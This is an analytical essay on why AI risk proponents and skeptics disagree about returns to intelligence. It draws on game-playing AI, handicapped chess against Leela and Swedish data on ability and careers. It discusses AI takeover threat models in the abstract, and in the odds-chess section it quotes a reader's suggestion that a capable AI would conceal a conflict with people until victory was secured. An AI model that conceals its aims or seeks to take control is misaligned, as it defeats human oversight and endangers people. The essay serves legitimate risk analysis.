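# Why AI risk proponents and skeptics discount each other's evidence on returns to intelligence

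## What the two sides disagree about

Proponents think there is a serious risk that advanced AI systems could take control of the world away from people or kill everyone, while skeptics doubt this. Much of the disagreement comes from different expectations about returns to intelligence, meaning how much more an agent can achieve in the world for a given increase in its cognitive ability, while its other resources stay the same. Proponents expect these returns to remain high beyond human-level intelligence, while skeptics expect them to fall off or be limited by other things.

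Proponents cite game-playing programs and the human lead over other apes, while skeptics cite the ordinary careers of most very clever people and the slow spread of AI through the economy. Each side accepts the other's observations but denies that they bear much on the returns to intelligence.

### Three curves

On a graph of achievement against ability, the returns to intelligence are the slope of the line. The slope may stay constant or increase, so that each step in ability adds at least as much achievement as the one before. It may decrease, so that more ability always helps, but by less each time. Or achievement may approach a cap that no amount of ability can exceed. Noughts and crosses has a cap because a careful child can always force a draw, even against a genius.

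Most of the data comes from near the human level, but the dispute is about agents far above it. Toy formulas show why this makes the dispute hard to settle. Let I stand for ability, with the human level at 1, and A for achievement. The rising curve could be A = I, the flattening one A = 1 + ln I and the capped one A = 2 − 1/I. All three have the same value and slope at the human level. For an agent 10 percent above that level, they give 1.100, 1.095 and 1.091, which no realistic measurement would tell apart. For an agent at ten times the human level, they give 10, 3.3 and 1.9.

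Measuring intelligence on a single horizontal axis is harder to justify than the picture suggests. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* treats general intelligence as an ability to reach many goals in many environments, and argues that it cannot be reduced to one linear quantity without arbitrary choices.

If that is right, "ten times human ability" has no fixed meaning. Stretching the ability axis can also turn a flattening curve into a straight one, so claims of diminishing returns mean little until someone specifies the unit of ability. A cap on returns, however, remains no matter how the axis is stretched. Ability also needs a definition separate from success. Patel (2026) points out in *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power* that if intelligence just means achieving one's goals across many domains, Stalin was the most intelligent person who ever lived.

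Whether an AI could take over depends more on how high the curve of returns to intelligence rises than on its shape. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the best-known proponent and a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), makes this point in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017). He calls the mistake "bounded, therefore harmless" and replies that a supernova is not infinitely hot, but a fireproof suit will not save anyone standing near it. *The Power of Intelligence* describes an often implicit assumption of "ample headroom", that a superintelligence could vastly outperform people in virtually every domain. Skeptics need the curve to level off low enough that people with good tools can hold their own against an AI, even if that is above the human level.

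### Two questions that are easy to confuse with this one

Many skeptics expect AI to become much more capable, which means moving far to the right on the graph. In *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*, the computer scientists Barak and Edelman expect AI to pass current human performance in software engineering, hacking, marketing and parts of science. For the sake of argument, they also grant a system far superior to all living humans in many fields. They question what such a system could do with its advantage. A new record on a mathematics or programming test therefore shows that a system has moved to the right, but doesn't show the shape of the curve.

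The other question is whether an AI system can turn intelligence into more intelligence. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, calls this "returns on cognitive reinvestment" and explains it with the first nuclear pile, which Enrico Fermi's team ran in Chicago in 1942. The number that mattered there was k, the average number of new neutrons that one neutron brought about through the fissions it caused. Above 1, the neutron count grew exponentially; Fermi's pile had k = 1.0006 and doubled its output every two minutes. Yudkowsky sketches three cases for AI:

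- With k below 1, the process fizzles. If work w on self-improvement yields only log(w), reinvesting the gain yields log(w + log(w)), and the sequence soon stops growing.
- With k slightly above 1, AI speeds up the world economy by degrees, and no single system matters much. Yudkowsky attributes roughly this view to the economist Robin Hanson.
- With k far above 1, a single system improves itself quickly enough to leave everyone else behind.

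The philosopher Thorstad examines the singularity hypothesis, which holds that self-improving systems will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than the people who made them.

Answering one question does not settle the other. Human engineers might build a system far above the human level without any self-improvement, and that system would still be dangerous if returns to intelligence keep rising. Yudkowsky wrote in the MIRI reply that self-improvement is only one part of the wider question of how capability grows, since Go programs had recently improved very fast without it. Conversely, a system might redesign itself to an enormous level of ability and still lack everything else it needed.

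### What intelligence runs short of

In economics, returns to one input can flatten when the other inputs it depends on are limited. *Machines of Loving Grace*, an October 2024 essay by Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, applies this idea to intelligence. An air force needs planes and pilots, and once every plane has a pilot, hiring more pilots does not help much. With 50 planes, adding pilots increases the number of crewed flights only up to 50, and ten more planes would raise that limit to 60. Amodei proposes to speak of "marginal returns to intelligence" in the same way, and to look for the complementary inputs that intelligence needs in order to have an effect.

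Amodei lists five such limits. Processes in the outside world take time, since cells can grow only so fast and many experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones. Data may be missing, as in particle physics, where there are plenty of theories but too few accelerator measurements to choose between them. Some systems are so chaotic that even a huge gain in ability would extend predictions only slightly. People impose constraints through laws, habits and governments, and his main example is clinical trials. Finally, the laws of physics can't be broken.

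Most of these limits loosen with time. A clever enough agent might help build the bigger accelerator, or find laboratory methods that replace slow experiments on animals. Amodei expects the other inputs to limit intelligence heavily at first, but he expects intelligence to find more and more ways around them later. Returns to intelligence therefore have a short-run curve, where the number of planes is fixed, and a long-run curve, where the agent can get more planes. Part of the disagreement comes from people drawing different curves. When Yudkowsky answers Chollet that smart agents try to bypass bottlenecks and often succeed, he is talking about the long run. A skeptic can accept this and still ask how long the short run lasts.

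Amodei rejects both the view that better-than-human intelligence would transform the world within days and the view that it would add very little. He thinks that having many more talented researchers could increase the rate of major discoveries in biology tenfold or more, and he cites the gene-editing technique CRISPR as one reason. Scientists had known of the underlying bacterial immune system since the 1980s, but by his account it took another 25 years for anyone to realize that it could be used to edit genes. The example is suggestive, but it was picked with hindsight, and nobody keeps a comparable list of ideas that brilliant people pursued for 25 years without success.

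Amodei believes in these limits but still worries about the danger. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, a later essay on risks, he says the same level of AI raises "civilizational concerns" for him, and Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) quotes his warning that humanity will soon hold "almost unimaginable power". Some of the limits he lists would also affect a hostile AI differently. He notes that an aligned system, one that shares human aims, would not want to break laws or harm people. A hostile system would not have that reluctance, so constraints such as clinical-trial rules would slow it less. But it would face people actively trying to stop it, which a drug developer usually does not.

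### Who stands where

Yudkowsky has argued for high returns to intelligence since long before the current AI boom. His opponents are grouped together as "skeptics," but their views differ considerably.

François Chollet, who created the programming library Keras, argued in a 2017 essay that intelligence is situational. A brain is one part of a system that includes a body, an environment and a culture, so improving the brain alone gains little. Barak and Edelman accept that raw cognitive ability can grow very large, but say its advantage shrinks as a task's time horizon lengthens. A machine can excel at designing a bridge because someone can check the design, but extra calculation does little for a company's ten-year strategy, which depends on too many unpredictable people. Barak and Edelman add that the relevant contest is between AI systems with long-term goals and humans with powerful short-term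 AI tools.

In their essay on AI as "normal technology" for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will have large effects only after organisations, laws and habits change, which takes decades. Electric dynamos took nearly 40 years after Edison's first central power station to show up in productivity statistics, because factory owners had to redesign their factories first. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that this would hold even if progress in AI methods sped up without limit, and they consider the usual idea of "superintelligence" incoherent. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to the essay, accepts that the effects will be gradual at first but denies that this makes AI continuous with earlier technologies.

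Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, likewise describe AI skeptics as the "more eclectic" camp, although they divide the camps differently, by whether people expect AI to transform society. That division makes it hard to place Barak and Edelman, who expect a great deal of change but no takeover. Because skeptics hold such varied views, an observation that refuted one could leave another's argument intact. If AI systems began to outperform human chief executives, for example, that would seriously weaken Barak and Edelman's argument, but Narayanan and Kapoor could still point to how few companies had handed over control.

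| Evidence | Who cites it | Who discounts it | Reason for discounting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programs beat every human at chess and Go | Yudkowsky, for MIRI | Barak and Edelman; Narayanan and Kapoor, for the Knight First Amendment Institute | Closed world: fixed rules, few legal moves, cheap repetition |
| The cleverest people do not hold the most power | Chollet; Barak and Edelman | Yudkowsky, for MIRI | Restricted range: all humans have nearly the same brain |
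| Humans dominate chimpanzees | Yudkowsky, for MIRI | Barak and Edelman | Culture: humans accumulate knowledge across generations |
| Science advances steadily and does not accelerate | Chollet | Yudkowsky, for MIRI | Clumsy institutions, which a single agent would not have |
| AI passes exams but changes work slowly | Narayanan and Kapoor, for the Knight First Amendment Institute | *AI is Not Normal Technology* | Early days: a slow start need not last |

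Almost no one in the table disputes the facts in its first column. Yudkowsky even says he broadly agrees with Chollet about the recent pace of science, which he blames on bureaucracy.

### Evidence against a claim, and no evidence at all

A likelihood ratio measures how far an observation should move someone between two rival hypotheses. Suppose the rivals are that the curve keeps rising above the human level and that it flattens there. Work out how probable the observation would be if the first were true, do the same for the second, and divide one by the other. Bayes' rule then gives:

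new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

Suppose someone starts at even odds and learns of an observation that had an 80 percent chance of occurring under the rising curve and a 20 percent chance under the flattening one. The ratio is 4, so they should become 80 percent confident in the rising curve. If the chances had been 60 and 55 percent, the ratio would have been about 1.09 and their confidence would have risen only from 50 to 52 percent. At a ratio of exactly 1, their confidence would not change. This calculation requires each hypothesis to assign a probability to the observation, which is one reason to like Yudkowsky's 2013 proposal to express each position as formal return-on-investment curves, so that its holders can state which underlying assumptions they think past observations have ruled out.

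A critic can respond to evidence for a claim in two ways. One is to offer evidence against the claim, an observation that is more probable if the claim is false. The other is to argue that the original observation was about equally probable whether or not the claim is true, and so never favoured either side.

Both kinds of objection appear within a few lines of the 2017 exchange. Chollet had argued that if brains were the deciding factor, people with extraordinary IQs would solve problems that others thought unsolvable and would take over the world. Yudkowsky first quotes a retort from the computer scientist Scott Aaronson: "von Neumann? Newton? Einstein?" These examples are evidence against at least the part of Chollet's claim about unsolvable problems. Yudkowsky then raises the other kind of objection. He can easily imagine a world in which a mind with a brain 100 times the size of John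 von Neumann's, thinking a million times faster, gets an enormous amount done, while von Neumann is no more impressive than he was in ours. If von Neumann's career would look the same whichever curve is true, its likelihood ratio is close to 1.

This second objection is the stronger of the two, but it proves a little less than Yudkowsky wants, because being able to imagine a world does not make it as probable as its rival. If curves that are steep above the human range also tend to be steep inside it, then modest differences in power between people do support the skeptics somewhat. The objection also applies to proponents, who cannot cite Newton to support their claims about minds far above the human range if the lives of geniuses are no evidence about such minds.

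Showing that victories at chess carry no information about politics does not show that AI would do badly in politics. It only returns the odds to what they were before anyone mentioned chess. Most objections also discount the evidence only partly. If a good objection cuts a likelihood ratio from 4 to 2, the person who raises it should still double their prior odds.

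## Game results and the closed-world objection

Go is a board game in which two players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid, each trying to surround more territory. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from the company DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, by four games to one. AlphaGo had learned partly from records of human games. A later version, AlphaGo Zero, used no human games and is proponents' clearest case that human ability is far below what is possible.

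### Three days of self-play

Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, describe how the program taught itself. A neural network takes in a board position and produces a probability for every possible move, p, and an estimate of who will win, v, which runs from −1 for a certain loss to +1 for a certain win. Before each move the program uses the network to guide 1,600 simulated continuations, and this search gives it a better set of move probabilities, π. The program plays both sides until the game ends and records the winner, z. Training then adjusts the network to reduce

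(z − v)² − π·log p

plus a small penalty that keeps the network's parameters from growing too large. The first term shrinks when the network predicts the winner correctly, and the second when its first guesses match what the search found. A better network makes the next round of searches stronger, and those searches give the network better targets to learn from.

AlphaGo Zero began with random moves and played 4.9 million games against itself in three days. After 36 hours it was stronger than the version that had beaten Lee Sedol, which DeepMind had trained over several months. After 72 hours it played that version under the conditions of the Lee Sedol match and won 100 games to 0, using 4 specialised chips against its opponent's 48. A larger AlphaGo Zero network, trained for 40 days, won 89 games out of 100 against AlphaGo Master, a program that had beaten top professionals 60–0 online.

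Proponents conclude that human skill is not an upper limit, which is hard to deny at least for Go. They also conclude that a machine can quickly overtake knowledge that people took thousands of years to collect. The paper supports this directly by comparing AlphaGo Zero, which taught itself, with a network of the same design trained to imitate human experts. The second network predicted human moves better, but AlphaGo Zero was beating it within a day. AlphaGo Zero also rediscovered many of the standard corner sequences that professionals play, and later favored previously unknown variants.

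AlphaGo Zero learned quickly in calendar time, but it needed far more games than any human champion. It played 4.9 million games in three days. If a serious game takes two hours, a person would need more than 1,100 years of continuous play to match that. AlphaGo Zero spent only about 0.4 seconds on each move, so a 200-move game took about 80 seconds, and it must have played well over 1,000 games at once.

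### Six properties of a closed world

Skeptics reply that Go is a closed world. Mind Matters' *Why AI Chess Champs Are Not Taking Over the World* quotes the computer scientist Pedro Domingos, who calls games "a very, very unusual thing". The objection is more useful when someone lists what makes them unusual:

- **Complete information.** Both players see the whole board at all times.
- **Fixed rules.** AlphaGo Zero had a perfect copy of the rules and used it to simulate what would follow from each move.
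- **Few legal moves.** A player can choose one of at most 361 points, or pass.
- **An exact score.** The rules determine who won, so the program always knows whether it succeeded.
- **Free resets.** A lost game costs nothing, and the next one starts from the same empty board.
- **A short horizon.** AlphaGo Zero's games ended after 722 moves at most.

Contests for power in the world have these properties only weakly or not at all. The skeptic concludes that a program's record at Go is no guide to how an AI would do in such a contest. This challenges the representativeness assumption, which holds that results in a tested domain carry over to contests for power. DeepMind's own paper gives the skeptic some support. Silver and colleagues list the rules, the scoring and the symmetries of the board as knowledge that someone would have to replace before using the method on another game. They also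 say that the method applies most directly to zero-sum games of perfect information, in which one player's gain is the other's loss and neither player has hidden information.

But the list combines two different worries. Free resets and an exact score explain how AlphaGo Zero became skilled, while complete information and a short horizon have more to do with how much a player gains from skill. Only the second worry concerns returns to intelligence. A system that acquired its abilities in some other way, for example by learning from an enormous amount of human writing, might be good at revolution without having practiced it millions of times. The lack of resets would then make such a system harder to build but no less dangerous.

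### The argument from horizon and chaos

Barak and Edelman offer the most developed version of the objection, which covers both worries. They begin with prediction, arguing that forecasts of a complicated system become less accurate the further ahead they look, until they are no better than a simple rule of thumb. Their main example is weather. Heavy computation improves forecasts for days to weeks ahead, but beyond that a supercomputer has little advantage over someone who looks up the average temperature for the time of year.

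A toy calculation shows why extra ability helps so little in weather forecasting. Suppose that a small error in measuring today's weather doubles every two days. Instruments 1,000 times more accurate would keep the forecast useful for about 20 days longer, because the smaller error would grow back to its original size in about ten doublings. Each further 20 days would require another thousandfold improvement in accuracy.

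Barak and Edelman think that economies and politics behave in much the same way, because they involve many people who are hard to predict and who react to one another. A plan with dozens of branching moves and countermoves, which they call "three-dimensional chess", would then have little advantage over a sensible rule of thumb. They cite the psychologist Philip Tetlock's advice that forecasters focus on questions of middling difficulty, because a simple rule is enough for easy questions and nothing helps with very hard ones.

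Their other argument is about learning. Suppose that a system takes H steps before it finds out whether it succeeded, and that at each step it has a probability q of running into a dead end. The chance of reaching the end with something to learn from is

(1 − q)^H

If each step carries a 1 percent risk of failure, a 100-step task gives a useful signal about 37 percent of the time, and a 1,000-step task does so about once in 23,000 attempts. AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo Zero that also plays chess, avoided this problem because few moves were legal and because it could return to an earlier position and try something else, which nobody can do with a failed company.

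Skill at responding to events can remain valuable even when long-range prediction fails, which weakens the argument about prediction. No Go player can foresee the board 100 moves ahead. AlphaGo Zero estimates its chance of winning from the present position and recalculates at every move, much as a pilot gets through turbulence without forecasting each gust. An agent can also collect things that are useful however events turn out, such as money, computers and allies.

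Skeptics can reasonably answer that AlphaGo Zero judged positions well only because it had seen the outcomes of millions of games, and there have not been millions of coups to learn from. But their objection then depends on the inability to start over and try again, and no longer on chaos. People have the same limitation, since a politician gets only one career. The contest would favour whoever learns more from a few examples, and the argument does not show that this would always be humans.

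Barak and Edelman's case also relies on people having AI tools of their own. They note in a footnote that teams of a human and a chess program regularly beat programs playing alone during the 1990s and 2000s. They know of no major tournament for such teams since AlphaZero appeared, presumably because the human would now be superfluous. This does not contradict their argument, since they count winning at chess as a short-term goal, but it does show that people with good tools can keep an advantage for years and then lose it.

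### Games without some of these properties

Game researchers have removed several of the six properties, so it is possible to check how much each one mattered.

Poker players must act without seeing their opponents' cards. In a 2018 remark quoted by Mind Matters, Noam Brown, then a doctoral student at Carnegie Mellon University, complained that most AI researchers had neglected such hidden information. *Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker* (2019), by Brown and Tuomas Sandholm, describes Pluribus, a program that learned six-player no-limit Texas hold'em by playing against copies of itself, without human data. During a hand, it also searched ahead, allowing for the possibility that its opponents would change their strategies. In the main experiment, Pluribus played 10,000 hands over 12 days against groups of five professionals. It won an average of 0.048 times the big blind (the larger of the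 two forced bets) per hand, with a standard error of 0.025.

Superhuman play therefore does not require complete information. Skeptics can still point to the small margin. Showing that Pluribus was better took thousands of hands and a statistical method for removing some of the luck, and anyone who played it for a single hand would have had a fair chance of coming out ahead. A struggle for control of the world might be more like one hand than 10,000, or it might consist of many small contests over which a slight edge would add up.

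StarCraft II is a video game about gathering resources, building an army and destroying an opponent's base. Players see only part of the map and act in real time. In *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (2019), Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues estimated that there are around 10^26 possible actions at each step. Their program, AlphaStar, first learned to imitate recorded human games, then trained in a league of programs, some of which were trained only to find weaknesses in the others. With limits on how fast it could act, AlphaStar ranked above 99.8 percent of the human players on the game's official ladder. This is an excellent result, but it does not show that AlphaStar could beat the best players in the world, and it depended on human examples.

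In the board game Diplomacy, seven players compete for control of Europe. They need allies to get far, so they negotiate in private, but they all reveal their moves at once and are free to break their promises. *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy by combining language models with strategic reasoning* (2022) describes Cicero, a program built by a team at Meta. A language model wrote Cicero's messages, while a separate planning component predicted what the other players would do and chose moves. Cicero played 40 games in an anonymous online league, scored more than twice the average of its human opponents, and finished in the top 10 percent of participants who had played more than one game. The team kept Cicero's planning close to human habits because a program that practises only with copies of itself can develop conventions that no human ally would understand.

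All these programs knew the rules before they started. ARC-AGI-3, a test released in March 2026, removes that advantage. A player enters a small game-like environment without instructions and has to find out by experiment what the controls do and what counts as winning. People can solve all the environments. The best AI system at release scored 0.50 percent, according to the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test. François Chollet, the skeptic who argued in 2017 that intelligence is situational, began the series of tests that includes ARC-AGI-3.

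In September 2026 the foundation published scores of 62.7 percent and 99.9 percent for OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The scores differ because of the harness, the software that passes observations to a model and manages what it keeps in view. The lower score comes from the foundation's standard harness, which it uses to compare models from every company. The higher score comes from a second harness, which uses OpenAI's own features for managing context. Both scores appeared on the same day, so the gap doesn't measure improvement in the model. A skeptic can point out that the engineers who designed the second harness supplied part of the performance. But even the lower score is far above 0.50 percent, and it would have been hard to reconcile with a prediction that unfamiliar rules would stop AI systems.

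| Game | System | What it lacks compared with Go | Human examples in training | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go | AlphaGo Zero | Nothing | None | 100–0 against the version that beat Lee Sedol |
| Poker | Pluribus | Complete information | None | Small but measurable profit against professionals |
| StarCraft II | AlphaStar | Complete information; few legal moves | Recorded games | Above 99.8 percent of ranked players |
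| Diplomacy | Cicero | Complete information; pure rivalry between players | Recorded games and messages | Top 10 percent of repeat players |
| ARC-AGI-3 | GPT-6 Astra | Known rules | General training on human writing | 62.7 or 99.9 percent, depending on the harness |

From Go to Diplomacy, the results become less one-sided and the systems depend more on human examples. We would expect this pattern if the closed-world objection were right, but it is weak evidence, because the projects also differed in date, budget and method, and a ladder rank can't be directly compared with a poker profit.

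Complete information and a small number of moves have turned out to matter less than many skeptics supposed, and known rules matter less than they did at the start of 2026. The other three properties have hardly been tested. Every game in the table has a definite way to win, is easy for its designers to rerun, and is short enough to repeat many times. A skeptic who wants to keep the objection should therefore base it on the lack of an exact score, the lack of resets and the long horizon.

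### Chess with missing pieces

In an ordinary game of chess both players start with the same pieces, so the result reveals nothing about how much skill can make up for a lack of resources. Chess players have an old way to measure this. The stronger player gives "odds" by starting without one or more pieces. The difference in skill can be put in numbers with Elo ratings. If one player's rating is d points below the other's, the weaker player's expected score per game, counting a draw as half a win, is

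1 / (1 + 10^(d/400))

In *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess*, the blogger titotal describes playing Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs, with Stockfish missing some of its pieces. Their ratings, about 1,100 for titotal and an estimated 3,549 for Stockfish, gave titotal a nominal chance of about 1 in 1.3 million in an even game. When Stockfish started without its queen, titotal won nine games out of ten. When it started without its two bishops, they were about level. When it was missing only a rook, titotal needed about 50 games to win once.

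The winning method was simply to avoid blunders and exchange pieces at every opportunity. Each exchange makes the extra queen a larger share of the remaining material and leaves the program fewer pieces to set traps with. The essay responded to the AI safety communicator Robert Miles, who had compared humanity facing a superior AI to an amateur playing a grandmaster. titotal replies that an amateur can win with an extra queen, and that people might have a much larger advantage than that over an AI they discovered early.

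But Stockfish is not designed to play with a piece missing. It chooses moves on the assumption that its opponent will reply as well as it would, and against such an opponent a player without a queen will lose. *Why Leela Plays Bad Moves (That Work)* uses rock-paper-scissors to explain the alternative, which is to exploit the opponent's habits. A player who chooses at random can't be exploited, but also gains no advantage over someone who always plays rock. To gain one, a player has to choose moves that would be mistakes against a perfect opponent.

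Volunteers have built versions of Leela Chess Zero, an open-source chess program, that play in this way. A commenter under *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds* explains that these versions train against networks that imitate human players. According to Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025), a person now needs to be close to international master level, one title below grandmaster, to break even in blitz when Leela starts without a queen. Blitz gives each player only a few minutes for the whole game, and titotal reports no such time limit, so the two results are not strictly comparable. Even so, anyone relying on the Stockfish games would have badly underestimated how far skill can make up for a missing queen.

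The strongest human players have tested the smaller handicaps. Kaufman's *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* and Chessdom's *Hikaru Nakamura vs Leela* report the games of Hikaru Nakamura, a grandmaster who excels at fast chess. Leela Chess Zero's *Fine tuning Lc0 network for odds games* (2024) gives the result of a slower match against the grandmaster Aleksandr Lenderman. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) describes a still larger handicap, in which Leela started without its queen and the human started without one knight.

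| Leela starts without | Time per player | Opponent | Leela's wins, draws, losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| A knight | 3 minutes + 2 seconds a move | Nakamura | 13, 2, 1 |
| A knight | 15 minutes + 10 seconds a move | Lenderman | 14, 2, 2 |
| A rook | 3 minutes + 2 seconds a move | Nakamura | 7, 5, 2 |
| A rook | 3 minutes + 2 seconds a move | Grandmasters in the world top 50 | 39, 11, 9 |
| A rook | 90 minutes + 30 seconds a move | 17 club players and masters, average rating 2,166 | 18, 8, 5 |

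The queen-for-knight challenge offered $300 to the first titled player who could come out ahead over 30 consecutive games. Several grandmasters failed before Jeffery Xiong, one of the best blitz players in the world, won the prize, scoring 20 to 14 after a losing first day.

Human players do much better against Leela when they have more time to think. Leela Chess Zero reports that, playing without a rook, Leela performed like a player rated 2,909 in blitz but only 2,321 when its opponents had 90 minutes and it still moved at blitz speed. Playing without a knight is also a bigger handicap in slow games. *Leela vs GM Joel Benjamin* (Leela Chess Zero, 2025) announced an eight-game match in which the grandmaster had an hour plus 30 seconds a move, while Leela moved almost instantly. Benjamin was leading 4 to 3 with one game to go, according to a post by Kaufman quoted in *GM Joel Benjamin vs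 Leela Knight Odds Classical match* (Blass, 2025).

Skeptics can point out that some handicap always defeats the program, and that people do better when they slow the game down and simplify it, which they might be able to do in a conflict with an AI. Proponents can answer that the size of the handicap keeps surprising people. For decades chess players assumed that a master with an extra rook would beat any opponent in a slow game, but in Jerusalem most of the masters failed to. The match with missing pieces also shows that extra skill still helps well above the human level, which even games cannot show once a program wins every time.

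The exchange rate between skill and material also depends on how strong the players are, because an extra piece is worth more to someone who knows how to use it. titotal quotes Kaufman's estimate that a player rated 2,400 can play without a knight on even terms against someone rated 1,800, a difference of 600 points. For a player rated 1,400, the difference is only 300 points, and among eight-year-olds it is perhaps 50. As a child, titotal used to lose even with an extra queen, against a father who was far weaker than Stockfish. So the value of humanity's advantage in factories, armies and numbers would depend on how competently people used it, which can't be learned from chess.

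Some of the data is also biased. *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds*, which collects games between Leela and ordinary players on the website Lichess, says its figures may overstate the program's strength. People who start winning tend to stop or move to a harder setting, and many copy Leela's fast pace, which makes them play worse. The prize games are better evidence because their players had a reason to try hard.

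Conflict with an AI would differ from odds chess in ways that favour both sides. In chess, both players know that the game has begun, and neither can gain pieces through persuasion. titotal accepts that secrets, betrayal and new technology would help the more intelligent party, while the AI might at first depend on people for electricity and hardware. One reader of the essay objects that a capable AI would hide the conflict from people until it had secured victory. Another points out that human players regularly beat the computer opponents in strategy games, although designers give those opponents large bonuses in resources.

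### What the objection predicts

Anyone can answer any game result with "That is still only a game," so no result could count against that objection. A skeptic who instead names the properties of games that matter has to predict what will happen when those properties change.

On long horizons, Barak and Edelman ask for experiments on how noise and unpredictability affect reinforcement learning, the method of learning from rewards that AlphaGo Zero used, and on whether larger models keep their advantage as noise increases. One could run such an experiment on a strategy game in which random events sometimes overturn the position. Too much randomness would make skill irrelevant and the results uninformative, so human experts should still reliably beat novices. If returns to intelligence flatten above the human level, the best AI systems should do hardly better than the experts under those conditions.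 If the systems beat the experts by a wide margin, the argument that chaos limits returns to intelligence is wrong about that kind of game.

Researchers could test how much resets matter by writing a long game with new rules and allowing each player a single attempt. The objection implies that an AI system that dominates after practice should lose most of its lead over people when neither side can practise. ARC-AGI-3 is a partial test, but its environments are small and each has a definite solution.

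A test could also refute Barak and Edelman's claim about human teams. Two groups could run simulated companies for several simulated years, one made up of people with AI tools and the other of AI systems alone. Barak and Edelman would expect the first group to hold its own, even if the AI were far better than people at each separate task. If the people turn out to be as superfluous as they became in chess, then the long time horizon did not keep them competitive.

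Odds games could test the disagreement because the two sides expect opposite results. Clancy, commenting on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggests that chess may be too restricted for a superior mind to find radically new ideas, and that such a mind may have more power in a more open game such as Go. A commenter on *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds* with hardly any chess experience reports a similar effect. This commenter lost repeatedly when Leela lacked only a queen, but beat it when it lacked both bishops and both knights, and attributed the win to how few options the program had left. If Clancy is right, a stronger player should overcome larger handicaps as games offer more options and last longer, whereas the closed-world objection implies that the handicaps it can overcome will shrink.

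## Differences between people and the restricted-range objection

The cleverest people are generally not the most powerful, which counts against the idea that extra intelligence brings a lot of power. François Chollet emphasized this in his 2017 essay. In a passage that MIRI quotes, he imagines a machine with a superhuman brain in a human body in the modern world, and expects it to achieve no more than a smart person does today. If it could do more, he argues, people with very high IQs would already have "exceptional levels of control over their environment", but they don't.

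Boaz Barak agreed with this much in a blog post about Chollet's essay. He wrote that some people have profoundly influenced history, but that intelligence was typically not the only thing that helped them. He mentioned William James Sidis, an American child prodigy who spent most of his adult life in obscurity.

### Swedish army tests

Single lives don't settle much, because anyone who cites Sidis can be answered with Newton. Sweden has better evidence, because its army tested about 90 percent of men born between 1951 and 1980, usually at age 18. In *Who Becomes a Politician?*, Dal Bó, Finan and colleagues (2017) linked the results to the men's later careers. The cognitive test covers problem solving and verbal, numerical, spatial and technical understanding, and is scored from 1 to 9. Each point is half a standard deviation (σ), the usual measure of spread. On a bell curve, a man 1σ above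 average outscores about 84 percent of the population, and a man 3σ above average outscores all but roughly 0.1 percent.

Barak and Edelman took the averages for several elite occupations from this study:

| Occupation | Average cognitive score | Distance above the mean | Annual earnings (thousand kronor) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chief executives, 10–24 employees | 5.8 | +0.4σ | 675 |
| Chief executives, 25–249 employees | 6.2 | +0.6σ | 1,046 |
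| Chief executives, 250 or more employees | 6.7 | +0.85σ | 1,926 |
| Mayors | 6.2 | +0.6σ | 679 |
| Members of parliament | 6.4 | +0.7σ | 802 |
| Lawyers and judges | 6.8 | +0.9σ | 568 |
| Economists | 7.0 | +1σ | 530 |
| Doctors | 7.4 | +1.2σ | 640 |

The heads of the largest firms earned three times as much as doctors but scored about a third of a standard deviation lower. Barak and Edelman take this as support for their view that intelligence matters less in jobs with long time horizons. They argue that if processing information quickly were the key to running companies or countries, leaders would come from the top 0.1 percent, at about +3σ. They find it implausible that firms would do better with cleverer chief executives than the ones they hire, given how much firms already pay.

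The test gives a bright man and a genius the same score, because the top score of 9 covers everyone in the top 4 percent. On Barak and Edelman's conversion, a profession made up entirely of geniuses would average +2σ, so the test could not have shown leaders at +3σ. The shortfall is still real, because the heads of large firms averaged 6.7, not 9. But the averages don't separately measure the people Chollet had in mind, whose IQs are far outside the normal range.

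The comparison with doctors has another weakness. According to Dal Bó and colleagues, Swedish universities admit students entirely on their school grades, so medical schools select people who do well in exams, whereas nobody has to pass an exam to become a chief executive. Doctors' high scores may therefore reflect the entrance requirement as much as the demands of the job.

Within a single career, more intelligence does seem to go with more power, though the differences in intelligence are modest. Chief executives' intelligence scores rise with the size of their firm. In politics, scores rise from unsuccessful candidates to local councillors, then mayors, then members of parliament. Elected politicians' lead over their own brothers is 70 percent as large as their lead over the population, so family background explains only part of it.

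### Does the advantage run out?

Skeptics would have a stronger case if the benefits of intelligence stopped increasing at some level that people reach. Keuschnigg, van de Rijt and Bol (2023), in *The plateauing of cognitive ability among top earners*, report something like this for 59,000 Swedish men. According to their abstract, reprinted on the economics blog Marginal Revolution (2023), ability and pay are strongly related overall, but above €60,000 a year average ability levels off at about one standard deviation above the mean. The top 1 percent of earners scored slightly lower than the men just below them in income. Linköping University (2023) adds that cognitive ability does not explain differences in prestige between elite occupations such as accountant, doctor and judge. The University of Amsterdam (2023) suggests luck and social background as likely reasons, and notes that the results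 cover only Swedish men and only cognitive skills.

The plateau could appear even if returns to intelligence never flattened. Keuschnigg and colleagues grouped men by earnings and compared how intelligent the groups were, whereas returns to intelligence are how much more a man can expect to earn if he is more intelligent. Suppose that each standard deviation of ability adds €10,000 to a man's salary, without limit, and that one man in a hundred, chosen at random, also receives a windfall of €200,000. The top 1 percent of earners will then be the men with windfalls, who as a group have average ability. Ability will rise with earnings and then drop sharply at the top, although the return to ability is the same for everyone.

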